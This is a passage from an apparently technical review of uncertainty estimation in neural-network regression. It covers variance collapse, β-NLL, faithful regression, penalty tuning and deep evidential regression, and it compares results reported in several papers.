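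With 10 parameters the coverage would be about 92%, and with 90 it would be about 35%. With 100 parameters the fit passes through every target and the interval has zero width. Statisticians usually divide the sum of squared residuals by $n - p$ instead of $n$, which recovers the noise variance of 1. Even then the interval covers only 89% of new targets, because it leaves out the error in the fitted mean.

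Neural networks have no such simple formula, since the number of weights doesn't determine how much noise training absorbs. Early stopping and penalties on large weights reduce the amount absorbed. But a network can predict the mean well and still understate the variance. Jordahn and colleagues point to research on "double descent", which found that the test error of very large networks can keep falling after they fit all their training data perfectly. Such a network may predict new targets well, but its training residuals are zero and contain no information about the noise.

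### Two early repairs

In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Skafte Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg demonstrated the problem on points scattered around the curve $x\sin x$, with noise that grows with $x$. A standard MVE network fitted the mean almost perfectly but predicted a variance well below the true one. Stirn and Knowles later found that the code for this experiment lacked a factor of one half in the log-variance term. That error alone halves the variance that minimizes the loss, so the example may exaggerate the problem. The original paper also used daily maximum temperatures from more than 130 years, where the spread across years gives a good estimate of each day's true variance. The standard network severely underestimated this variance too.

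Skafte Detlefsen and colleagues combined four changes. First, they filled each training batch with groups of near neighbours and reweighted the examples to keep the loss unbiased, because the usual small random batches often contain only one point from any neighbourhood and so give little information about the variance there. Second, they never updated the mean and the variance in the same step. Third, their network outputs a distribution over variances instead of a single variance, which turns the Gaussian prediction into a Student's $t$-distribution with heavier tails. This matters when data are scarce, because about 68% of squared residuals from Gaussian noise are smaller than the true variance, so an estimate from very few points tends to come out low. Fourth, the stated variance moves towards a preset value as inputs get further from the training data.

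The combined method had the best log-likelihood (the negative of the NLL) on 10 of 13 datasets. On the concrete-strength data it scored $-1.78$, against $-4.23$ for a standard network and $-3.06$ for a deep ensemble. Local batches and the $t$-distribution contributed most. The main drawback is the neighbour search, which compares every pair of examples before training and relies on distances that are not very informative for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

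The gains disappeared when Stirn and Knowles reran the comparison with early stopping for every method. The combined method scored worse than a standard network on all ten datasets they tried. On the concrete data, it scored $-3.66$ and the standard network scored $-3.06$. Early stopping may already have prevented most of the collapse. They used the same held-out examples to decide when to stop training and to score the result, which makes every method's scores look somewhat better than they should.

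Their own fix puts a prior on the precision, $1/\sigma^2$. The network outputs a Gamma distribution over the precision at each input, and the loss penalizes departures from the prior. With a Gamma prior, the penalty eventually grows in proportion to the precision, while the benefit of a smaller variance grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so a variance of zero no longer minimizes the loss.

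The prior sets a minimum variance, but that minimum need not match the true noise. One of the priors was a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 0.001, for targets scaled to a variance of 1. If the mean fits a training target exactly and the network is flexible enough, the best predictive variance under this prior is 0.002, or a standard deviation of about 0.045. This value depends only on the prior, so it would be the same whether the true noise was 0.05 or 0.5. More data does not help, because the network predicts a separate precision for each example and the prior penalizes each one separately.

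The choice of prior therefore matters a lot. On the energy data, the log-likelihood was $-4.52$ with a fixed mixture of Gamma distributions, $-0.48$ with a standard network, and $0.49$ with a mixture whose parameters were learned. The learned version had the best log-likelihood on five of ten datasets. It was best or statistically tied for best on seven, but so was a plain $t$-distribution without a prior. The prior's clearer benefit was preventing extremely large variances. On the superconductivity data, the average stated variance exceeded the average squared residual by about 160,000 for the plain $t$-distribution and by about 10 with the learned prior.

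### Two penalties and five kinds of fit

Wong-Toi and colleagues studied a more familiar remedy, a penalty on large weights, and asked how strong it should be for each output. They used one network with weights $\theta$ for the mean and another with weights $\phi$ for the precision, and minimised

$$\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_\mu\|\theta\|^2 + \lambda_\sigma\|\phi\|^2.$$

A very large $\lambda_\mu$ forces the mean to be constant, and a very large $\lambda_\sigma$ does the same to the stated width. Both penalties can range from zero to infinity, which makes a systematic search awkward, so they rewrote the loss as

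$$\rho\,\mathrm{NLL} + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma\|\theta\|^2 + (1-\gamma)\|\phi\|^2\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight on the data and $\gamma$ is the mean's share of the total penalty. The two forms have the same solutions when $\lambda_\mu = \gamma(1-\rho)/\rho$ and $\lambda_\sigma = (1-\gamma)(1-\rho)/\rho$. Since $\rho$ and $\gamma$ both lie between 0 and 1, every combination of penalties is a point in a square.

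Researchers trained networks six times at each combination of settings, using 22 values per setting, on simulated data and four standard datasets from the public UCI repository. The square grid of settings divided into five regions, as a phase diagram divides temperatures and pressures into ice, water and steam.

| Region | Where it lies | Mean | Stated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_\mathrm{I}$ | Low $\rho$ | Constant | Constant |
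| $U_\mathrm{II}$ | Higher $\rho$, high $\gamma$ | Nearly constant | Absorbs the pattern that the mean missed |
| $O_\mathrm{I}$ | $\rho$ near 1, or low $\gamma$ | Passes through the targets | Close to zero |
| $O_\mathrm{II}$ | High $\rho$ and high $\gamma$ | Does not overfit | Copies the size of each training residual |
| $S$ | Between the others | Follows the pattern | Follows the noise |

Variance collapse occurs in region $O_\mathrm{I}$, but the widths in $O_\mathrm{II}$ are also unreliable, even if the mean is exactly right. When a training target happens to fall close to the mean, the network states a tiny width there, although a new target at that input would vary as much as any other. If each stated standard deviation equals the size of one Gaussian residual, the nominal 95% interval covers only 70% of new targets.

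Some of the boundaries are sharp, and a small change in the penalties can turn an overfitted mean into a flat one. To check that this was not specific to their networks, Wong-Toi and colleagues used a *field theory*, a tool from physics for quantities that have a value at every point in space, such as electric charge density. A physicist looks for the arrangement with the lowest energy. In their version, which leaves out the details of the network, the two fields are the mean and the precision. These can be any smooth functions of the input, and the energy is the loss plus a penalty on the average squared slope of each function.

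For evenly spread inputs, with $\Lambda = 1/\sigma^2$ for the precision, any solution must satisfy

$$\Lambda r = -\frac{2(1-\rho)}{\rho}\,\gamma\,\mu'', \qquad r^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda} + \frac{4(1-\rho)}{\rho}\,(1-\gamma)\,\Lambda''.$$

The first equation allows a nonzero residual only where the penalty limits the curvature of the mean, $\mu''$. In the second, the stated variance equals the squared residual, apart from a term for the curvature of the precision. Without penalties ($\rho = 1$), the first equation requires a residual of zero and the second a variance of zero, and so an infinite precision. No finite solution exists, so the variance collapses as before. With penalties, numerical solutions for one-dimensional data produced a similar map of regions, though the theory does not predict where the boundaries lie for a real dataset.

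### A search along the diagonal

Searching only the line $\rho = 1 - \gamma$, rather than the whole square, takes $N$ trained models instead of $N^2$. The line runs from the underfitting corner to the overfitting corner, and it crossed region $S$ in every map. Along this line, $\lambda_\mu = (1-\rho)^2/\rho$ and $\lambda_\sigma = 1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$ the penalties are 8.1 on the mean and 0.9 on the variance, and at $\rho = 0.9$ they are 0.011 and 0.1. This shortcut is based only on the observed shape of the maps and has no proof behind it.

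Wong-Toi and colleagues compared the models chosen this way with β-NLL, a modified loss from 2022 that reduces how much the stated variance affects the training of the mean. They scored the mean by its squared error and the stated standard deviation by its average squared difference from the absolute residual. Besides the UCI data, they used ClimSim, a set of climate simulations with about 10 million training examples, where the models predict solar flux from 124 inputs. In 2025 they published new results for β-NLL, and most were far better than the old ones.

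| Dataset | Mean error, diagonal search | Mean error, β-NLL (2023) | Mean error, β-NLL (2025) | Width error, diagonal search | Width error, β-NLL (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.11 | 15.0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 852 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Power | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Yacht | 0.01 | 340 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| ClimSim solar flux | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

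The very large advantage on the housing and yacht data in 2023 therefore came mostly from a badly trained competing model. The 2023 paper's appendix gives 34 instead of 340 for the yacht data. On the housing data, β-NLL now predicts the mean more accurately. The search's error of 1.22 on that data is roughly what a constant prediction would get, since the targets have a variance of about 1.

The search still has the lower width error on all five datasets, but collapse can also lower it. If the errors are Gaussian and the widths are correct, the width error should be about 40% of the mean's squared error, whereas widths of zero make the two equal. They are nearly equal on the power data (0.0343 and 0.0350) and the yacht data (0.0076 and 0.0077), and both are 0.7968 on a simulated sine curve. Widths about 60% too large would also make them equal, but the calibration error, which is the average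 gap on the calibration plot, would then be only about 0.07. The reported calibration errors are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.25, and widths of zero give 0.25. The chosen models had therefore most likely collapsed on these three datasets.

The way the models were selected may explain this. Wong-Toi and colleagues found a clear dip in test errors along the diagonal, but they chose the models they compared by their errors on the training data. A collapsed model does perfectly on that criterion because its training residuals and widths are both zero. The ClimSim result is more encouraging. Its width error is 41% of the mean's squared error, which is close to the ideal, although its calibration error of 0.15 is still large.

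They also compared the search with ensembles of six networks trained on the ordinary NLL. Some of these had stated standard deviations that diverged to infinity on test data, and their width error on ClimSim was 4.6 billion. On the power data, however, the ensemble beat the search on the mean, the width and calibration.

### What the 2025 study changes

In 2025, Wong-Toi and colleagues also added a proof that the field theory's loss has no lower bound if either penalty is zero. They set the mean equal to the observed targets and the precision to a constant $C$. The residuals are then zero, the constant precision has no slope to penalise, and the loss falls without limit as $C$ grows. They conclude that both penalties must be positive.

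But the same construction works when both penalties are positive, because the slope penalty on the mean does not depend on $C$. Slope penalties alone are therefore not enough, and the accompanying proof that a best solution exists requires an upper bound on the precision. The weight penalty in the actual networks gives better protection because, with their softplus output, a penalty on all the weights of the precision network grows faster than the reward for a higher precision.

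The 2025 study also found that, with identical data and penalties, some networks overfitted and others underfitted, depending only on their random starting weights. A penalty that works in one run may therefore fail in the next. The field theory, by contrast, gave almost the same solution every time.

Wong-Toi and colleagues also propose a Bayesian version of the theory, which treats the penalties as prior beliefs about smoothness. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread of repeated field-theory solutions. If these solutions barely differ, the estimate will be close to zero however little data there is.

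Even a one-dimensional search requires training many models, about 100 per dataset in these experiments. Jordahn and colleagues argue that such tuning is often infeasible for large networks. They also doubt that restraining the mean is the right approach, since very large networks can predict better after fitting their training data perfectly. They prefer to fit the variance on held-out data, as Nix and Weigend did by swapping the halves of their dataset.

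## Why stated variances come out too large where the mean is badly fitted

Fitting the variance on held-out data corrects for noise that the mean fitted during training, but not for a pattern that the mean never learned, because that error is just as large on held-out examples. The variance output then includes this error as well as the noise. The NLL also trains the mean more weakly wherever the stated variance is large, so an error that more training should have removed can persist.

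### The pull on the mean

The gradient with respect to the mean is the residual divided by the stated variance. A hard point with a residual of 1 and a variance of 1 therefore has a gradient of 1, while an easy point with a residual of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001 has a gradient of 100. Under squared error, the gradients would be 1 and 0.01. In this example each variance equals the squared residual, so the gradient is $r/r^2 = 1/r$, which grows as the fit improves. Both points affect the same network weights, so the easy point largely determines the direction of each update.

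*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as undersampling. Training the mean on the NLL is equivalent to training it on squared error with each example sampled with probability proportional to $1/\sigma^2(x)$. The easy point above would be sampled 10,000 times as often as the hard one. The effect also reinforces itself, because the points the network fits first keep gaining weight.

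This can trap gradient descent in a wrong solution, as Nix and Weigend warned in 1994. Sluijterman and colleagues give a small example with 100 targets drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and 100 from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model fits a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. The NLL then has one minimum near 2 and another near 5. The minimum near 5 is lower by about 0.8 nats per target, but if the variances are kept matched to the residuals during training, a model that starts with a mean below about 3.4 converges to the minimum near 2. Its estimated standard deviation for the second group is then about 3, roughly 30 times the true value.

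### A sine curve that stays unfitted

Seitzer and colleagues' main demonstration uses a curve that should be easy to fit. They took 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 12 and set $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on squared error, reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. When trained on the Gaussian NLL, the same network still had not fitted part of the curve after 10 million updates.

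The poor fit persisted with other random seeds and optimisers. Larger networks and higher learning rates did somewhat better, but no configuration brought the root-mean-square error below 0.1, ten times the noise. A flat line through this sine wave has an error of 0.28, so the overall error would be 0.1 if the fit were still flat over about an eighth of the curve.

Where the fitted curve stays flat, the stated standard deviation matches the error at 0.28, which is 28 times the noise. Checking the coverage of 95% intervals would not reveal the problem, because they extend 0.55 to either side and the true curve never rises above 0.4. The NLL is about 3.3 nats per point worse there than with the correct mean and variance, so the optimum is in the right place but training fails to reach it.

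Seitzer and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that early in training the network finds roughly the best straight line and adjusts the variance to the residuals. Errors above and below the line cancel, so on average nothing pushes the mean away from it until random batches or uneven data break the symmetry. The second cause involves the features in the last hidden layer. Seitzer and colleagues measured how much these features bend from place to place and found that they became more varied in the regions that the network later fitted but remained nearly flat in the region where it got stuck.

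The weighting explains why the network does not recover from this start. Once it fits some of the waves, the variance there falls towards 0.0001. The effective probability of sampling a point in the unfitted region then drops from the uniform rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

A training curve can hide the problem. The average error may look flat because the network is still improving its fit at points where the error is already tiny. Seitzer and colleagues recommend plotting a histogram of the residuals on a logarithmic scale, which shows the well-fitted and badly fitted points as separate groups.

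### Two models of moving objects

The sine curve is artificial, so Seitzer and colleagues also trained networks to predict how an object will move from its current state and an agent's action. Robots can use such dynamics models to plan. One dataset, ObjectSlide, has 180,000 steps from a simulated agent that slides an object along a line. The other, Fetch-PickAndPlace, has 840,000 steps from a simulated robot arm that lifts objects.

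On ObjectSlide, NLL training fitted the easy steps very accurately but left a long tail of steps with large errors and large stated variances. Seitzer and colleagues found that the steps in this tail mattered most because they captured non-trivial physical interactions, presumably the moments when the agent pushes the object. A model that has learned only that untouched objects stay still predicts most steps accurately but is of little use for planning.

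A large variance is appropriate if these steps are simply harder to predict. To test this for the robot arm, Seitzer and colleagues compared the NLL's effective sampling rates with the rates implied by the residuals of a network trained on squared error. The NLL effectively sampled the difficult steps far less often than their difficulty justified, and some of them almost never.

### β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each example's loss by a power of its own stated variance:

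$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \big\lfloor \sigma^{2\beta}(x) \big\rfloor \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} \right), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

The brackets mark a *stop-gradient*, which means that training treats the factor as a constant. Without it, the loss for $\beta = 1$ would simplify to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\log\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}r^2$. The residual would then have no influence on the variance, and the best variance would be about 0.37 for every input. With the stop-gradient, the derivatives are

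$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{r}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}.$$

The variance still moves towards the squared residual, as under the ordinary NLL. Only the strength of each point's pull changes:

| β | Pull of the hard point ($r=1$, $\sigma^2=1$) | Pull of the easy point ($r=0.01$, $\sigma^2=0.0001$) |
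|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary NLL) | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (same as squared error) | 1 | 0.01 |

The change makes small variances adjust more slowly. Most networks output something close to the log variance, and the derivative with respect to the log variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^{2\beta}(1 - r^2/\sigma^2)$. Suppose a stated variance of 0.0001 is four times too small. The gradient is $-1.5$ under the ordinary NLL but only $-0.00015$ with $\beta = 1$. This may be one reason why likelihoods often drop again as $\beta$ approaches 1. On ObjectSlide, the log-likelihood was 9.28 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 6.58 for $\beta = 1$. Seitzer and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$ as a starting point.

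The table below compares it with the ordinary NLL, squared error and a Student's $t$-distribution. Mean errors are root-mean-square errors, and higher log-likelihoods are better. The units differ from row to row.

| Task | Mean error: NLL | β = 0.5 | Squared error | Log-likelihood: NLL | β = 0.5 | Student's $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 | 11.30 |
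| Fetch-PickAndPlace | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.72 | 24.68 | 30.44 |
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −3.22 | −2.41 | −2.46 |
| Naval | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 12.46 | 13.99 | 12.47 |
| Concrete | 6.08 | 5.61 | 4.96 | −3.25 | −3.29 | −3.07 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 | −2.86 | −2.47 | −1.23 |
| Depth from photographs | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.378 | −4.52 | −7.50 | not tested |

β-NLL greatly improved accuracy on the two dynamics tasks, where its mean error was even slightly lower than that of squared error. It was also much less sensitive to network size and learning rate across 96 configurations per loss. Results on the smaller UCI datasets were more mixed. β-NLL nearly doubled the mean error on the yacht data, and squared error was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 datasets, compared with 7 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 5 for the ordinary NLL.

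$\beta$-NLL does less well on likelihood. On the depth data, it improved the mean by under 2% and made the log-likelihood much worse. The $t$-distribution had the best or tied-best likelihood on 10 of the 12 UCI datasets, compared with 5 for $\beta$-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$, although the $t$-distribution's means were often less accurate. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that the $t$-distribution is less affected by wrong variances because it allows for uncertainty about the variance.

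β-NLL also leaves the failure described in the previous section in place, because the variance still learns from training residuals. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested this with networks that infer a simulator's settings from its output. With $\beta = 1$ the log-likelihood rose by about 0.9 nats, less than a tenth of the gain from the paper's own method, cross-fitting. The mean's accuracy barely changed, and the networks were still overconfident.

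### Separating the gradients

In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter standard. They call a network with a variance output *faithful* if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained on squared error alone. To achieve this, they multiply the mean's gradient by the stated variance, which leaves the plain residual, as in β-NLL with $\beta = 1$. Unlike β-NLL, they also stop the variance's gradient from changing the layers that both outputs share.

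After these changes, the shared layers and the mean output receive the same updates as they would under squared error, provided that both runs use the same starting weights and random seed. The predicted means are therefore the same at every training step.

Stirn and colleagues compared the methods on 498 noisy points around the curve $x \sin x$, for $x$ between 2.5 and 7.5, plus one isolated point on each side. The ordinary NLL network quickly fitted most of the points, but it missed the isolated point at $x = 9.5$ by a wide margin and raised its variance there until that point had almost no influence on the fit. With $\beta = 0.5$ the problem was milder but still visible. With $\beta = 1$ or faithful training, the mean passed through both isolated points.

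On the naval data, with targets scaled to a variance of 1, the mean error was 0.533 with the NLL, 0.159 with $\beta = 0.5$, 0.026 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.025 with faithful training. On the yacht data, $\beta = 0.5$ matched squared error exactly, although it had done worse than the NLL on the same data in Seitzer and colleagues' tests. The yacht data has only 308 examples, so differences in training setup can easily matter more than the loss.

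Stirn and colleagues count faithful regression as best or tied for best in log-likelihood on all 11 UCI datasets. But they exclude any method whose mean is significantly worse than the squared-error baseline, and they judge ties by comparing whole distributions of scores, which gives little weight to a few very bad predictions. On the Boston housing data, the average log-likelihood was $-17.4$ for faithful regression, $-2.0$ for the ordinary NLL, and $-0.97$ for a constant variance of 1, so some of the variances predicted by faithful regression must have been far too small.

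Another drawback is that layers trained only for the mean can lose the information that determines the noise, as in the earlier example with $x_1$ and $x_2$. In 2023, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues built a test for this from images of handwritten digits in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*. They rotated each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees and had a network predict the angle. The targets had noise with a standard deviation of $11c + 1$ degrees, where $c$ is the digit shown. The standard deviation is thus 1 degree for a zero and 100 degrees for a nine, but a network can learn the mean without distinguishing the digits.

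The faithful network's log-likelihood was $-5.56$, almost the same as the $-5.55$ of a model with constant variance, while β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ reached $-5.36$. Immer and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the digit from each network's last hidden layer. The classifier was right 51% of the time for the faithful network and 72% for β-NLL, so the faithful network had kept less of the information it needed to predict the variance.

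On a version with pictures of clothing, the faithful network's mean also failed, with an error of 51.8 degrees, the same as a constant prediction would get. Immer and colleagues attribute this to the restricted variance, but by Stirn and colleagues' theorem, that restriction alone can't affect the mean. A constant-variance model with automatically chosen penalties reached an error of 18.7 degrees, so the more likely cause is the penalty that a grid search selected for the faithful network.

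*CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise for predicting the properties of air particles, where labels are expensive. It trains the mean on squared error and multiplies the variance's gradient by 0.1 before it reaches the shared layers. Those layers can then keep some information about the noise, but the weight of 0.1 is another setting to choose.

### Changing the schedule or the penalties

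Sluijterman and colleagues keep the NLL but change the training procedure. Their warm-up solved the sine problem, though the variance was slightly overfitted. The warm-up has to last until the mean has fitted the hard regions too, because the ordinary weighting returns afterwards.

Penalising the variance part of the network more strongly than the mean part also solved the sine problem, even without a warm-up, but equal penalties did not. The stronger penalty helps because it stops the variance from rising sharply in one region to cover a bad fit. Another example uses data around the curve $x^2$, with noise that grows towards the edges. With too strong a penalty on the variance, the stated width was nearly constant. A moderate penalty gave the right mean and the right widths. With a weaker one, the network raised the variance on the right-hand side instead of following the curve, and with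 no penalty it did not learn the mean at all.

The right penalty depends on the data. For two linear models, one for the mean and one for the log variance, Sluijterman and colleagues show that the best penalty for each is proportional to $p/\|b\|^2$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $b$ is the vector of their true values. A nearly constant function has small coefficients, so it needs a strong penalty. Noise levels usually vary more smoothly than means, so Sluijterman and colleagues suggest penalising the variance about ten times as strongly as the mean when a search takes too much computation.

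### Natural parameters and a Bayesian treatment

Immer and colleagues change what the network outputs. Instead of a mean and a variance, it predicts the Gaussian's *natural parameters*,

$$\eta_1 = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \eta_2 = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The NLL is jointly convex in these two numbers, which it is not in the mean and the log variance. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial \eta_1} = \mu - y, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial \eta_2} = \sigma^2 + \mu^2 - y^2,$$

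and neither contains a division by the variance. The hard point pulls on $\eta_1$ with strength 1 and the easy point with strength 0.01, as under squared error. But $\eta_1$ is not the mean, and a given change in it moves the mean in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The outputs can also become very large. To represent the sine curve correctly, $\eta_1$ would have to swing between −4,000 and 4,000.

The other half of their method is a *Laplace approximation*, which uses a Gaussian centered on the trained weights to describe which weights remain plausible after training. They use it to estimate how well each penalty strength explains the training data, which lets them set a separate penalty for each layer without a validation set. They also average predictions over the plausible weights, which adds a term for epistemic uncertainty.

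The results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the Bayesian treatment rather than from the natural parameters. With ordinary penalties and a single set of weights, natural parameters gave a higher log-likelihood than the mean and variance on five of eight UCI datasets, an equal one on two and a lower one on the yacht data. With the full Bayesian treatment, the ordinary mean and variance was the best method on five of the eight datasets. In the clothing test with grid-searched penalties, natural parameters had a larger mean error than the plain NLL (24.3 against 20.1 degrees). With automatic penalties the two were nearly equal, at 18.1 and 18.3.

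### When down-weighting helps

All these remedies weaken the link between the variance and the mean for at least part of training. Yet, as shown earlier, weighting by the inverse of the true noise variance can make the mean more precise. Whether the weighting helps depends largely on whether the stated variance reflects noise or a poor fit. According to Sluijterman and colleagues, the weighting favours low-noise regions when the mean fits well, but if the fit is bad, it favours whatever the network already predicts accurately.

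Setting $\beta = 0.5$ can keep much of the benefit. In the earlier example of two measurements, weighting by $1/\sigma$ reduces the variance of the average from 2.5 to 1.125, which is 86% of the possible reduction to 0.9.

Some of the evidence fits this. Stirn and colleagues trained networks to predict how strongly CRISPR-Cas13, a tool for suppressing genes, acts on a given RNA sequence. The ordinary NLL gave a less accurate mean than squared error on all six versions of the data, while $\beta = 0.5$ gave a more accurate mean on five and an equally accurate one on the sixth. The differences were at most about 3%. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that faithful regression can't make such gains, because it is designed to give the same mean as squared error. In Immer and colleagues' clothing test, where the noise varies a hundredfold, the ordinary NLL had a smaller error than β-NLL with either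 $\beta = 0.5$ (23.5 degrees) or $\beta = 1$ (25.5 degrees).

The Halo study of electricity prices provides the broadest evidence for learning the variance. Its two Gaussian models used β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$, so the results don't show that full inverse-variance weighting is safe. Each result also comes from a single training run. For one Gaussian model in the German market, switching between two reasonable sets of training settings changed the squared error by 6%, more than twice that model's average gain of 2.6%.

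Cataldo argues that these results differ from those of Stirn and colleagues because electricity prices have changing volatility for the network to learn, while the earlier study's models had no such signal. That is too strong, since Stirn and colleagues found that noise in the CRISPR data depends on the sequence. A simpler explanation is that real differences in noise help the mean only if the network already fits it reasonably well.

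A large stated variance can come from noise in the data or from a badly fitted mean, and the variance alone doesn't show which. To check, one can train the same network on squared error, as in Stirn and colleagues' baseline, and compare the two means on held-out data. If the squared-error network's mean is much more accurate where the NLL network stated a large variance, most of that variance was not noise.

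The failure may also be less common in large networks than the early work suggests. Jordahn and colleagues did not observe it when they trained until the mean had converged, and they suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training too soon because they were monitoring the validation NLL. Stopping too soon could explain part of Seitzer and colleagues' evidence, since they selected their dynamics models by validation likelihood. It does not explain the sine curve, which a fairly small network still had not fitted after 100 times as many updates as it needed when trained with squared error.

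## Deep evidential regression: four outputs and a penalty on errors

*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019; final version presented at NeurIPS 2020) aims to separate the noise and the ignorance that an MVE network can mix in its single variance. The method uses one network and one pass, and trains only on ordinary labelled data. Some earlier classification methods also need only one pass, but they learn where to be uncertain by training on out-of-distribution inputs, which are hard to choose in advance for most regression problems.

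### A distribution over Gaussians

DER, like MVE, assumes that the target at each input follows a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. An MVE network gives one value for each parameter, whereas a DER network gives a probability distribution over both to represent uncertainty about which Gaussian is right. Bayesian neural networks also represent uncertainty with a probability distribution, but they place it over the network's weights. Haußmann and colleagues explain that evidential methods place it over the parameters of the predictive distribution.

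DER uses the *normal-inverse-gamma* (NIG) distribution, which amounts to a recipe for drawing a Gaussian at random:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\gamma, \sigma^2/\nu\big).$$

The variance comes from an inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to $(\sigma^2)^{-\alpha-1}e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$. The mean then comes from a Gaussian centered on $\gamma$, whose variance is the drawn variance divided by $\nu$. Nearly all the Gaussians drawn this way look alike when $\nu$ and $\alpha$ are large, but they differ widely when both are small.

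The network has one output unit for each of the four parameters. The prediction $\gamma$ can be any number. A softplus function keeps the other three positive, and adding 1 to $\alpha$ keeps it above 1, which the variance formulas require. The average of $\mu$ over the plausible Gaussians is $\gamma$, which serves as the prediction. The average of $\sigma^2$ gives the aleatoric variance $V_a$, and the spread of $\mu$ gives the epistemic variance $V_e$:

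$$V_a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad V_e = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$. Suppose the network's outputs for the parcel are $\gamma = 50$, $\nu = 2.25$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 18$. The aleatoric variance is then $18/2 = 9$ and the epistemic variance is $9/2.25 = 4$. The ensemble described earlier needed five networks to produce the same two variances.

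Statisticians often interpret the NIG parameters as a summary of imagined observations. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) derives this interpretation, in which the distribution holds as much information as $\nu$ measurements of the mean and $2\alpha$ measurements of the variance. In the example, that is 2.25 measurements of the mean and 6 of the variance.

Amini and colleagues define the total *evidence* as $2\nu + \alpha$, which is 7.5 here. Meinert and Lavin argue that the sum of the two counts, $\nu + 2\alpha$, would be more natural. The choice affects training because the loss penalizes evidence. Under the original definition, an extra imagined measurement of the mean adds 2 to the evidence, while one of the variance adds 0.5. Averaging the counts instead of adding them would only rescale the penalty, as Amini and colleagues told a reviewer, but rescaling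 does not change the relative weight of the two counts.

### From four numbers to an interval

To make a prediction interval, we need the distribution of the target itself, averaged over all the Gaussians that the NIG considers plausible. For a fixed $\sigma^2$, the target is an uncertain mean plus noise. The mean contributes a variance of $\sigma^2/\nu$ and the noise contributes $\sigma^2$, so

$$y \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\gamma,\; \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\nu}{\nu}\Big).$$

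Averaging this Gaussian over the inverse-gamma distribution removes $\sigma^2$ and leaves

$$p(y) \propto \left[\beta + \frac{\nu\,(y-\gamma)^2}{2(1+\nu)}\right]^{-(\alpha+1/2)}.$$

This is a Student's $t$-distribution centered on $\gamma$, with $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom and squared scale

$$s^2 = \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}.$$

Fewer degrees of freedom give the distribution heavier tails, and it approaches a Gaussian as $\alpha$ grows. Its variance is $s^2\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which equals the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances.

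For the parcel, $s^2 = 18 \times 3.25/(2.25 \times 3) = 8.67$, so the scale is 2.94 hours. With 6 degrees of freedom, 95% of the probability lies within 2.447 scale units, or 7.2 hours, of the center, so the interval runs from 42.8 to 57.2 hours. A Gaussian with the same total variance of 13 gives almost the same interval, 42.9 to 57.1. The $t$-distribution's heavier tails matter more at the 99% level, where its interval runs from 39.1 to 60.9 hours and the Gaussian's from 40.7 to 59.3.

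The formulas are easy to mix up. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression on Visual Script Features* (2026) labels $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$ the total predictive variance, although it is only the epistemic part. For the parcel, this mistake would give a total variance of 4 instead of 13.

### The loss

The main part of the loss is the NLL of the $t$-distribution. With $\Omega = 2\beta(1+\nu)$, it is

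$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{NLL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\nu} - \alpha\log\Omega + \big(\alpha+\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\log\big((y-\gamma)^2\nu + \Omega\big) + \log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\frac{1}{2})}.$$

Amini and colleagues add a penalty equal to the absolute error times the evidence:

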